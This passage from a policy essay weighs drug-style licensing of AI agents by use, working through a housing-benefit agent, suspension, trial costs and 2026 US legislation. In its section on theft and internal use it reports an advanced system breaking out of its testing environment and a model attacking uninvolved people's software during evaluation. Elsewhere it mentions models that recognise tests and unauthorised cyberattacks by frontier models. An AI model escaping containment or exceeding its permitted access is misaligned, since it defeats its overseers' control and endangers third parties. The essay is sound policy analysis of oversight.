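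The builder can check for model changes itself by running the same test every night, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in October 2024. If a change in the model alters 1% of decisions, a nightly run of 200 fixed applications has an 87% chance of including at least one altered decision. That assumes the agent otherwise gives the same answers every night. Language models often vary between runs, so the builder would first have to measure the normal variation and might need many more than 200 cases. The test would also miss a change that affects only situations the 200 applications don't cover.

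### Why reports on different versions cannot simply be pooled

Suppose offices report 30 wrongful refusals in 60,000 applications with release 3.1, or one in 2,000. The builder then introduces release 3.2, and offices report 20 in the first 10,000 applications, or one in 500. The new release's rate is four times the old one's, but pooling the two gives 50 in 70,000, or one in 1,400, which looks like only a modest rise.

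Pooling records across versions can also make a new version look better tested than it is. If release 3.1 had handled 60,000 applications without a wrongful refusal, the rule of three would put its rate of wrongful refusals below one in 20,000. Pooling would apply that estimate to release 3.2 before it had handled any applications.

Some of the old evidence remains useful, however. If the two releases give identical answers on 99% of replayed applications, the record of 3.1 is still informative about those cases, and reviewers can focus on the other 1%. Reports about the office, such as caseworkers not reading drafts, may still apply in full.

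The proportional reporting ratio works for versions of an agent as well as for drugs. If 12 of 200 reports on release 3.2 concern misread payslips, compared with 20 of 2,000 on earlier releases, the ratio is 6. That would be a reason to look at the payslips, but the builder would have to move quickly because the release may be out of use within a year. Drug regulators have more time, since they can learn about a risk four years after approval and still protect future patients.

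### Suspending an agent

When Merck withdrew Vioxx, patients still had tablets at home. But a builder that runs the housing agent on its own servers can stop it in every city within minutes. If a city runs an open model on its own computers, the city would have to stop the agent or lose access to the official income records.

The speed is valuable, but 300 cities would lose the agent at the same time. Suppose a caseworker needs two hours to assess an application without it, so the office's 600 applications a month would take 1,200 hours. If its eight caseworkers have 960 hours a month between them for this work, the backlog grows by 120 applications a month. If the city has cut the team to four, it grows by 360. A fault that makes the agent wrongly refuse one applicant in 200 affects three families a month in this office, so a full suspension could leave many more families short of rent money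 than the fault does. But the three wrongly refused families may suffer much more, especially if they lose their homes before anyone corrects the mistake.

The regulator should have milder measures than full suspension. It could order the builder to return to the previous release, if the developer still runs the older model. It could exclude the applications that the agent gets wrong, such as those with payslips from one employer. It could also reduce the daily limit or require two caseworkers to read every draft. Full suspension makes sense when nobody knows which cases the fault affects, or when the harm is irreversible, as when an agent reveals the address of someone hiding from a violent partner.

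The licence should also specify who can lift a suspension. In mid-2026, frontier models that could find large numbers of unknown software flaws were deployed, suspended and redeployed in quick succession. Williams and Scurrell object that no independent evaluator could contest those decisions. The regulator could require the corrected release of the housing agent to pass the original tests and the cases that led to the suspension.

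Suspension is a credible threat only if the office can work without the agent. The licence could require the office to do so for one week each year, while the regulator records how fast the backlog grows. Caseworkers would keep their skills, and the city would find out before an emergency whether it had cut too many caseworkers.

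## The argument for licensing agents by use, premise by premise

A week without the agent each year costs the city money, and so do the trials, the audits and the second caseworker who checks refusals. Whether a government should impose these costs depends on an argument with six premises:

1. An agent's safety depends on its task, its setting and the people who supervise it.
2. A regulator can describe a use precisely enough to license it.
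3. Applicants can gather the evidence at a bearable cost.
4. Somebody would usually detect use outside the licence.
5. Licences prevent more harm than they cause by delaying useful agents and keeping some firms and customers out.
6. The gravest harms from AI arise when organisations deploy it.

The first five premises support the conclusion that licensing by use is worth having. The sixth supports a stronger conclusion, that a government with such licences has dealt with the worst dangers. If the sixth is false, licences could still prevent thousands of wrongful refusals, but the government would need other measures to deal with the worst dangers.

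The first, second and fourth premises hold in part. Safety varies with the setting, but some dangers are present wherever the model runs. A regulator can describe a defined job much more easily than a general assistant. Breaches are easy to detect when the agent needs an outside system that can check its licence, but hard to detect when it needs no such system or when the breach is a caseworker's failure to pay attention.

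### The price of evidence

Carpenter and Ezell point out that the experiments a firm must run before drug approval cost much more than the agency's decision. The same would probably be true of agents, so the third premise depends on who pays for the trials and how many customers share the cost.

Suppose caseworkers from another city judge 3,000 of the housing-benefit agent's decisions without seeing its drafts. At two hours per decision, this trial takes 6,000 hours. If the agent saves one hour per application, an office with 600 applications a month would take ten months to save that much time. If 300 such offices split the work, each office's share would be 20 hours. Even if the trial were repeated every four months to keep up with new models, each office's share would be only 60 hours a year, compared with the 7,200 hours the agent saves it.

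Trials are much harder to justify financially for rare tasks. If a task comes up 500 times a year nationwide, a trial of 3,000 cases would take six years and cost more than the agent could save. These uses would need a lighter process, such as registering the use and reporting the results.

Very rare harms are hard to rule out by counting cases, even for common tasks. By the rule of three, showing that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than one in 10 million cases would take 30 million cases without a disaster. The 300 offices together handle 2.16 million applications a year, so they would need about 14 years. A safety case for harms this rare has to rely on barriers that an engineer can inspect directly, such as the agent's lack of access to the payment system. The third premise is therefore plausible for common tasks with visible errors, but false for very rare catastrophes.

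### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell doubted that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI, partly because disasters are hard to count. They listed the conditions that make approval workable for drugs and asked whether AI met them. They took no position on whether the benefits of drug approval outweigh its drawbacks. An agent licensed for one use meets some of their conditions better than a frontier model does, but others worse.

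The regulator first needs an identifiable product. In drug regulation this is the molecule, and the law helps define when a molecule counts as new. An AI model's risks can change when somebody trains it further or connects it to new tools, and it is still hard to say when it has become a different product. In July, members of both parties introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of the most advanced AI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill leaves an official at the Department of Commerce to define a "substantial modification". An agent with a fixed release, fixed tools and fixed instructions is easier to identify, provided the developer doesn't change the model behind it.

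The regulator also has to know which firms to watch. In 2024 the leading developers were well known, but outsiders knew little about the industry's structure, partly because nobody regulated it. Regulated firms set up compliance departments, whose records make the firms easier to supervise. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would create a public register of large frontier developers and require them to disclose their owners. This would largely tell the regulator which developers to watch, but not which firms build agents. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a cloud provider might notice an unregistered developer. But anyone with a rented model can build a housing agent, and there could be thousands of builders.

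Risk has to be measurable too. Doctors have decades of figures on how often drugs damage the liver and what then happens to the patient. For frontier AI, some conceivable disasters have no known probability, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Experts can look for dangers by trying to make a model misbehave, which is called red teaming. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, in which regulators did not include a steep enough fall in house prices. In the two years since their paper, models that recognise tests have made some results harder to interpret. But wrongful refusals of housing benefit are much more like liver damage, because an auditor knows what they are and can count them.

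The fourth condition is that the regulator can observe the testing. Drug firms find it hard to hide a trial, because they need permission to start one and doctors outside the firm usually take part. AI developers can test in private. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. Outside scrutiny has since improved somewhat, as METR's reviews of Anthropic show, but METR depended on the company's cooperation. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo annual outside audits. For a licensed use, the regulator could make the builder register its trial before starting and could recruit the reviewers itself.

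Finally, the rules must be enforceable. American health insurers do a lot to enforce drug rules, because they generally pay only for listed products from recognised providers. A public income register would help enforce agent licensing in a similar way if it turned away unlicensed agents. Carpenter and Ezell worried that AI companies would move to countries with laxer rules, although European drug regulators moved towards the stricter American standards. A builder that sells to city offices can't escape the rules by moving abroad, because its customers stay where they are, but it is much harder to enforce the rules against a foreign firm that offers legal advice over the internet.

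Licensing by use therefore makes the product and its ordinary risks easier to define, but regulators must supervise many more firms. Carpenter and Ezell thought regulators could overcome some of the obstacles by learning from lighter rules first. American drug law developed this way. From 1906 the federal government could inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but it had no general power to require evidence of safety before sale until 1938, and firms did not have to prove that drugs worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell concede that this approach is weak for AI because the worst disasters may leave little chance to apply the lesson.

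### The cost of waiting and the cost of not testing

The 1938 law followed a disaster that a cheap test would have prevented. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI models, recounts that in 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a new liquid form of a common strep drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. Requiring a toxicity test would have delayed the medicine only briefly.

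Modern drug trials take years, and patients can die while they wait. The years of life that cancer patients gained from accelerated approval are a rough measure of what they would have lost under a stricter rule. The heart disease that Vioxx caused shows the harm that too lax a rule can do. The two estimates cannot be subtracted from each other, since they measure different things and come from different drugs, but both are large enough to show that speed and caution can each do harm.

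Regulators also hear more about harm from what they approve than about harm from delay. A patient injured by an approved drug can testify before Congress, but when a patient dies before a drug is approved, the relatives rarely know that it would have helped. In the housing office, a family can appeal a wrongful refusal, but a family that waits two extra months because the city has no agent will probably blame the backlog.

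A calculation shows what the fifth premise depends on. Suppose firms want to sell 100 agents, of which 90 are sound and ten have a serious fault. A sound agent is worth $10,000 a month to its users. A faulty one does $50,000 of harm a month, and without licensing nobody would notice for a year. The regulator takes six months to review each agent and catches eight of the ten faulty ones.

Harm prevented: 8 × 12 × $50,000 = $4.8 million

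Benefit lost: 90 × 6 × $10,000 = $5.4 million

In this example, licensing does slightly more harm than good. If the review took three months, the lost benefit would fall to $2.7 million and licensing would be worthwhile. But if complaints exposed a faulty agent within three months, licensing would prevent only $1.2 million of harm and would not be worthwhile even with the faster review.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out the cost of the trials, the good agents that nobody builds because of the licence, and the bad ones that firms fix before applying. They also treat a family's eviction as equivalent to some number of hours of office work. Still, they suggest where the premise is likely to be true. Licensing is most valuable when faults stay hidden for a long time or do irreversible damage, as when an agent wrongly stops people's rent money. It is probably not worth having for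 an agent that drafts meeting minutes, because the people who attended will see the mistakes.

Conditional approval improves the trade-off by letting the agent start in one city while the evidence comes in, but the other 299 cities would still have to wait.

### Whom a licence would exclude

Large firms can afford lawyers and trials more easily than small ones. At $50 an hour, the 6,000 hours of checking would cost $300,000, which is trivial for Google but could put a start-up with one customer out of business. Carpenter and Ezell expect large developers to cope better with heavy reporting duties. They also suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms, so the concentration that critics fear may make the regulator's job manageable.

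One answer is to scale a firm's duties to its size. The FRONTIER Act does this, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. According to PolicyRisk, the act covers developers with revenue above $50 million and has a further threshold at $5 billion. This is reasonable for frontier models, which only rich companies can afford to train. But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is, because a three-person firm's agent can stop rent payments as effectively as a large company's.

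A regulator should therefore lower the cost for small firms without lowering the standard. It could publish a common set of test applications, let every builder rely on the same file about the underlying model, and charge fees in proportion to sales. A first licence may also make it easier for later applicants to get one, as IDx-DR's authorisation did for Aeye Health.

Exclusion can harm customers as well as firms. Utah hesitated to require full medical records for AI renewals partly for this reason. A rule that a well-organised hospital or city can easily follow may keep the agent out of the places with the worst backlogs. The fifth premise therefore depends on the regulator giving small institutions a workable way to comply, such as shared reviewing teams.

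### Theft, internal use and accumulated harm

For medicines, the sixth premise is nearly true. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, and few people would want to steal it. The main exception is harm to volunteers in trials. But AI can cause serious harm without being deployed under a licence, or even when every deployment is licensed.

Theft is the simplest case. Somebody who steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards, and neither the thief nor his customers will apply for a licence. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in September 2026 security researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI and gained access to many of its algorithmic secrets. A month later the FBI arrested an alleged spy whom OpenAI had discovered, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).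 Training secrets are less immediately useful than the model itself, but a company that cannot protect its secrets may also struggle to protect its models. Only rules on the developer's security can address theft.

Developers also use and test models before they sell them. In a July statement published by Representative Lori Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin said that one of the country's most advanced systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never meant to touch. Claude Mythos 5's attempt to attack uninvolved people's software also happened during an evaluation. A licence required only before an agent is sold would have come too late in both cases.

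The most important internal use may be AI research. Anthropic said in September that AI led more than a quarter of its research and development work. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports METR's later estimate that the pace of AI improvement at the company had doubled in a year, largely because of AI's help. If AI systems come to design their own successors with little supervision, the most dangerous use of an agent may be one with no outside customer.

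A regulator could still license that use. "Running training experiments at this laboratory" has a task, a setting, tools and supervisors, much like checking housing-benefit applications. The licence would have to apply to use rather than sale. The main obstacle would be detecting unlicensed use, since the developer owns the computers, employs the users and holds the logs. *Certified Safe* lists secret deployment inside the company as one of the main challenges for its own scheme.

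Harm can also add up across many licensed uses. If each of the 300 offices wrongly refuses one applicant in 1,000, each will make about seven such mistakes a year, and together they will make about 2,160. Caseworkers alone might make more. The greater danger is that the same people are harmed each time. Suppose a family applies for housing benefit, school meals, a bank loan and a job, and four agents each misread one payslip in 100. All four will misread the family's payslip once in 100 million cases if their errors are independent, but if they run on the same model and make the same mistakes, it could happen almost once in 100, even though each agent might meet the terms of its licence.

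Antibiotics cause a similar problem. Each prescription may be right for the patient, but together they breed resistant bacteria that harm people who never took the drug. No single licence applicant is responsible for the combined effect of the licensed agents, so a regulator would have to examine it separately, perhaps by comparing refusals across agencies each year. The regulator could also limit how many essential services depend on one model, although some services would then have to use a less accurate one.

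The sixth premise is too strong. Deployment probably causes most of the everyday harm from AI agents, but licensing each use would not prevent several of the most catastrophic possibilities.

### Other ways to control the risk

*Certified Safe* covers much of what licensing by use leaves out. It proposes that a regulator approve the model itself, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies a type of aircraft. A developer that planned to train a model with more than a set amount of computation would first need permission, and have to describe the model, predict its abilities and show its security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" listing the conditions of lawful use and the safety measures that must continue.

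This scheme can address theft and dangerous training runs because it starts before the model exists. But nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements for a safe general model, or which experiments would reliably show that a model meets them. Computation is also an imperfect way to identify dangerous models. The proposal acknowledges all these difficulties.

The aviation record it cites was excellent. When it was published in 2024, American commercial flights had caused only two deaths since 2010. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington and killed 67 people. Certifying a type of aircraft does not determine how close to an airport's landing path helicopters may fly, and approving a model would not determine who checks refusals in a housing office. Model approval and licensing by use deal with different parts of the problem, and each licence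 could rely on the deployment card as a shared file.

*Safe Before Sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, applies FDA-style oversight to foundation models. Carpenter and Ezell cite it for the idea that a regulator may want to approve what deployers do as well as what developers do. A 2024 report from the AI Now Institute in New York, which also draws lessons from the FDA, emphasises the information that approval makes companies produce. On that view, licensing could be useful even if the regulator rarely refused anyone, because a city that buys an agent today often has little evidence beyond the seller's claims.

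Existing regulators could also handle AI within their own fields, as the FDA and the solicitors' regulator already do. They know the work and have powers over the professionals involved. This approach is more a way to carry out licensing by use than an alternative to it. However, some fields have no strong regulator, and a dozen agencies might each examine the same model. A shared file on each model would reduce the duplication, but someone would have to maintain it.

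Liability, the rule that a company must pay for the harm it causes, avoids the delay of licensing and covers harms that no regulator foresaw. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. But a family that wants to sue over a wrongful refusal has to know that an agent was involved, show that it caused the loss and find a lawyer willing to take a small case. A builder with $2 million in assets also has little more to lose by causing $500 million of damage than by causing $2 million. Liability works best when harm is visible, traceable and small enough for the company to afford, while the case for licensing is strongest when harm is hidden. The two can be combined, as they are for American drug companies.

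The government could also license private inspectors, who would compete to check AI companies. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed such "regulatory markets" in 2023. Policy Gradients praises the FRONTIER Act for taking a similar approach, which could attract engineers who know the technology better than civil servants do. But inspectors might compete for business by being lenient. The fentanyl manufacturers policed their own programme weakly, which is a warning about relying on firms that profit from sales. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would require a government watchdog to report every year on whether the inspectors were still independent. Letting the regulator assign inspectors to companies would be a stronger safeguard.

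### The political position in late 2026

"There will not be an FDA for AI," Sriram Krishnan, the Trump administration's departing AI adviser, told the *Financial Times* on 3 July, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). He said a central agency would put "sand in the gears" of progress by forcing companies to hire a team of lawyers before they could release a model.

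A few weeks earlier, however, the same government had forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of its Mythos model and paused a launch by OpenAI. It did both without a licensing system to govern such decisions. Intervening this way can stop a dangerous model quickly, but companies cannot prepare for a standard that nobody has published. This weakens Krishnan's objection to red tape, since an unpredictable veto may also slow companies down.

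Some of the industry now wants more regulation. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips "are not enough". But on 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that his company, Anthropic, had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

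The FRONTIER Act would go further, requiring developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and allowing fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's activities by emergency order when a catastrophe is imminent. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the July version would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The second objection is serious because regulators have learned much from whistleblowers in the drug industry.

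In September 2026, Senate leaders of both parties were working on a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Nobody had yet published its text. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes other proposals from Democrats in both chambers, including a federal agency to set standards, "constant oversight" of frontier models, a liability bill and a ban on superintelligence.

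The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted that in early 2027 Congress would pass a bill requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved. But President Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers (Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026). Even with 56 senators and 261 representatives, the most Hashim thought likely the morning after the election, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the threat of a veto should push Congress towards lighter rules.

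Democrats have not settled on a plan. A senator proposed a special committee on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026), while colleagues debated how to act quickly. In early December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) cited unauthorised cyberattacks by frontier models as a reason for growing concern. Another such attack could change votes more quickly than any argument about costs.

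States may move first. In November, a report commissioned by California's governor called for state powers to order emergency shutdowns and to limit how far AI systems may improve themselves. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported that the governor-elect had promised to start work on the report's recommendations in January. They also described a revised FRONTIER Act that adds a category of catastrophic risk from self-improving AI.

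Most of these proposals concern the most powerful models and the companies that train them, so they address the dangers that licensing by use handles worst but would do little about ordinary agents. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a firm with $5 million in revenue could rent a model, build a housing-benefit agent and sell it to 300 cities without anyone's permission.
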